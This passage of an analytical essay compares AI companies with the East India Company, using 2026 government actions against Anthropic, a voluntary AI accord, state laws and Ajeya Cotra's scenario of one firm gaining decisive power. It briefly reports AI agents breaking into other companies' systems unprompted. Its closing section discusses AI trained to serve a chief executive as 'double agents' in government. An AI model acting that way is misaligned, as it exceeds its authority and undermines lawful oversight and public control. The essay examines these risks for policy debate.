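The precedent supports only part of Miller's argument. The Company did acquire powers in stages, and those who granted them did not foresee the result. But it also asked for many of those powers and used an army to get others. The argument holds only if AI systems similarly want something of their own and keep pursuing it as their responsibilities grow. We can't tell from the Company's history whether future systems will be like that, because it depends on how developers train them.

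If Miller is right, the AI companies would be more like the Crown that issued the charters, and not in the position Dalrymple and Stanger describe. They would be granting powers that they might later be unable to take back.

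## Which powers of a state do AI companies have, and who can check them?

AI companies have none of the sovereign powers that the East India Company had in India. They have some quasi-sovereign power because they control products that governments want, but in 2026 the US government twice used far stronger powers against one of them.

### Power by power

The Company was near the height of its power around 1803.

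| Power | The Company | AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Nearly 200,000 soldiers | None, though they sell models to armed forces |
| Taxation | The revenues of Bengal, from 1765 | None; customers choose to pay |
| Making and judging rules | Civil and criminal courts | Terms of use, backed by refusing service |
| Treaties | Treaties with Indian rulers | Contracts and voluntary agreements with governments |
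| War and peace | A charter power from 1661 | None |
| Legal monopoly | British trade with India until 1813 and China until 1833 | None |
| Legal source of power | Royal charters and Mughal grants | Ordinary company and contract law |

AI companies most resemble a state when they make rules. A developer decides what its model should refuse to do, and users have little say. Conor McGlynn, writing in Compact, draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that the design of software regulates people because it determines what they can do online. But the worst penalty an AI company can impose by itself is to close an account, whereas the East India Company's courts could decide who owned an estate.

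Some of their decisions also look like foreign policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If a state did this, it would be called an embargo. But sellers can generally refuse customers, and Anthropic was hardly defying the US government, since the Pentagon lists some of those firms as Chinese military companies.

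The nearest thing AI companies have to armed force is hacking. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners in April 2026, could find and exploit software flaws. In September The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI agents breaking into other companies' systems without being told to. A company that ordered such an attack would be committing a crime, whereas the East India Company's charter made its wars legal.

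The lack of a charter also puts lawmakers at a disadvantage. Parliament could cut back the Company's privileges whenever its charter came up for renewal, but an AI company's legal existence has no expiry date, so Congress has to decide to act without a renewal deadline to prompt it.

### Violence, territory and the June order

In *TiB 176*, an issue of his newsletter, the investor Matt Clifford doubts that comparing Facebook to the Company helps at all, and his objection applies to AI companies too. He says the Company's power came from its ability to use violence on a large scale within a particular territory, while Facebook's came from an entirely different source. Many of the powers in the table depended on the army. The Company could collect taxes and enforce judgments because it could send soldiers, and a firm without soldiers can do neither.

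Territory is a related problem because, as McGlynn points out, sovereignty traditionally belongs to states that govern a place and its people. The internet's cables and computers were all inside some country's borders, even when early enthusiasts declared cyberspace independent of governments. *Digital Sovereigns* (Bollerman, 2024), a master's thesis, argues that the largest technology firms do resemble states, and mentions company campuses with their own housing and health care. But the people on those campuses still pay taxes to a government and call its police, and the companies need its courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

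An order in June 2026 showed how much Anthropic depends on the US government's permission to offer its models. On 12 June, the government told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It complied, although it said it considered the flaw minor.

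Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, expressly disclaimed any authority to create a licensing system for AI models. The government instead used export controls to take the models off the market. It lifted the controls at the end of the month after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

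Clifford argues that governments "can and will act decisively" when a company threatens their essential interests. His example is that Britain nationalised the Company once it became a grave threat, but that took 85 years from the first major Act, and the Company's officials in Calcutta were months away by sea. The June order is better evidence for his argument, because Washington acted in one evening.

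*Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, quotes a French government advisory council that called the suspension of Fable the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". A French ministry that relied on Fable would have lost it whether Anthropic or Washington made the decision, and would have had no vote in either.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The other confrontation began with a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department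 of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The weapons limit is a judgment about what a product is fit for, which a manufacturer can reasonably make, but the surveillance limit is more like a legislator's decision, because it would forbid something Congress has so far allowed.

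On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

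The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and it got opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic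 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

Hegseth thought Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer (2026) makes the same case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Fried adds that terms such as "human in the loop" are vague, so whoever interprets them in a crisis takes on some of a commander's authority. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave some evidence for this worry when he told the California court that Anthropic's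 leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

The veto would have been weak, though. The California court found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic trains each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority's point is fair, because although Anthropic could not have cut off troops during a battle, as Musk reportedly did with Starlink, it could shape how the next model behaved.

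The California judge thought the government was making a public example of a critic. The Pentagon's conduct supports this view. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared it a danger, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's ban on contractors also covered business unrelated to the military. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

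On the whole, this looks more like a state disciplining a company than a company governing a state. A company with a real veto would have kept its contract, or at least imposed some penalty on the Pentagon for breaking it. But the outcome does not show that the Pentagon should have the final say on surveillance, a question Congress could settle but has not.

The dispute also tests whether an army can come to depend on one company's model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Even so, the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude. According to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. A government may want a model that is clearly ahead of its rivals even if it has called the supplier a security risk.

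### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with six technology leaders: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk. Trump called it "almost like a constitution, in a way".

The accord asks each company to monitor its models during training and deployment for misbehaviour and for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should make sure these controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them independently. A committee of the company's board should receive the reports.

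The AI accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already take some of these steps or had promised to. Zuckerberg said that the leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

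The document signed by a president and six executives binds nobody, though it looks a little like a treaty. A constitution is useful because somebody other than its signers can enforce it, and this document has no such enforcer. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit. Burke did not believe that any corporation had ever properly checked itself, so he would not have expected much from these arrangements.

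Some binding rules exist, mostly in the states. California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

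Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would set up a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would have the strictest rule on releases, requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model.

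### Is anything in disguise?

The heads of the AI companies say fairly openly that their power is the kind a government holds. After the Pentagon dispute, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* quotes this and reports that he also called for a debate on whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI. Amodei said of the same dispute that Congress needed to act. After the June order, he said through his company that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set by law.

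Burke's word "disguise" could still fit despite this candour, because he meant that the Company did political work in a commercial form, not that it hid its powers. An AI company mostly does commercial work, building software and selling access to it. But a few of its decisions are political, such as who may use a model that can break into computers. Burke's word fits those decisions much better than it fits the company as a whole.

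The names technology firms choose also suggest the reverse of Burke's phrase, a merchant in the disguise of a state. The Company gave its officials humble titles, whereas technology firms prefer names grander than their powers justify. McGlynn notes that Anthropic has a "Constitution" for its models, and that Meta set up an Oversight Board that works as a private "Supreme Court" for disputes about what people may post.

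AI companies can also shape rules by asking for them. They know more about their models than any regulator, so officials may rely on them for technical standards, and large developers can afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival. In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside tests and let the government block risky training. The Trump adviser David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

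The charge is plausible but hard to prove, because a sincere proposal and a self-serving one could contain much the same rules. Whether a company accepts rules that hurt it would be better evidence, and so far the record is mixed. Anthropic complied with the June order, but in the same statement it asked for a power to block models and objected to the government blocking one.

### If one company pulled ahead

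The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is worried because she expects people to need AI more and more to protect themselves from other AI. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need it to stop killings by drone.

At present the leading companies are within a few months of each other, so a customer who distrusts one can use another. Cotra thinks this could change once AI does most AI research, because a lead of a few months would then contain far more progress. If AI made research ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's systems might then be so far ahead that no rival's AI could defend against them.

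Police and armies would have to rely on that one company. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, double agents would in effect be running the government. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. In either case, it would have the armed force missing from the table above without raising an army.

She considers trying to keep several companies evenly matched, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. One would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training a model to do otherwise. Outsiders would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

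The events of 2026 show a problem with each rule. The first would force companies to sell models that may be too dangerous to sell, such as the one Anthropic held back in April. The second protects people only as far as the law does. A model that followed only the law might have helped with the surveillance that Amodei objected to, since he conceded that some of it was legal.

Cotra does not mention Burke, but Burke's remark about "a commonwealth without a people", whose officials had no public to watch them, also fits her scenario. Many people watch AI companies today, including rivals, customers and the companies' own staff. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against the Pentagon, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that did most of its work with AI and kept its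 best models to itself would have fewer employees who could object and fewer outsiders who knew what it could do. Under Cotra's first rule, outsiders could at least buy and test the models the company was using.

One objection is that no government would let things get that far. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch argues that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling what the models are trained to obey and when companies release them. The June export order and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggest that Washington would at least try to intervene. But it would have to notice in time, which would be harder if the company kept its lead secret. Linch does not find nationalisation reassuring, because it would also concentrate power. A president who decided what the most capable AI obeyed would hold much the same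 power that Cotra fears a chief executive could gain.
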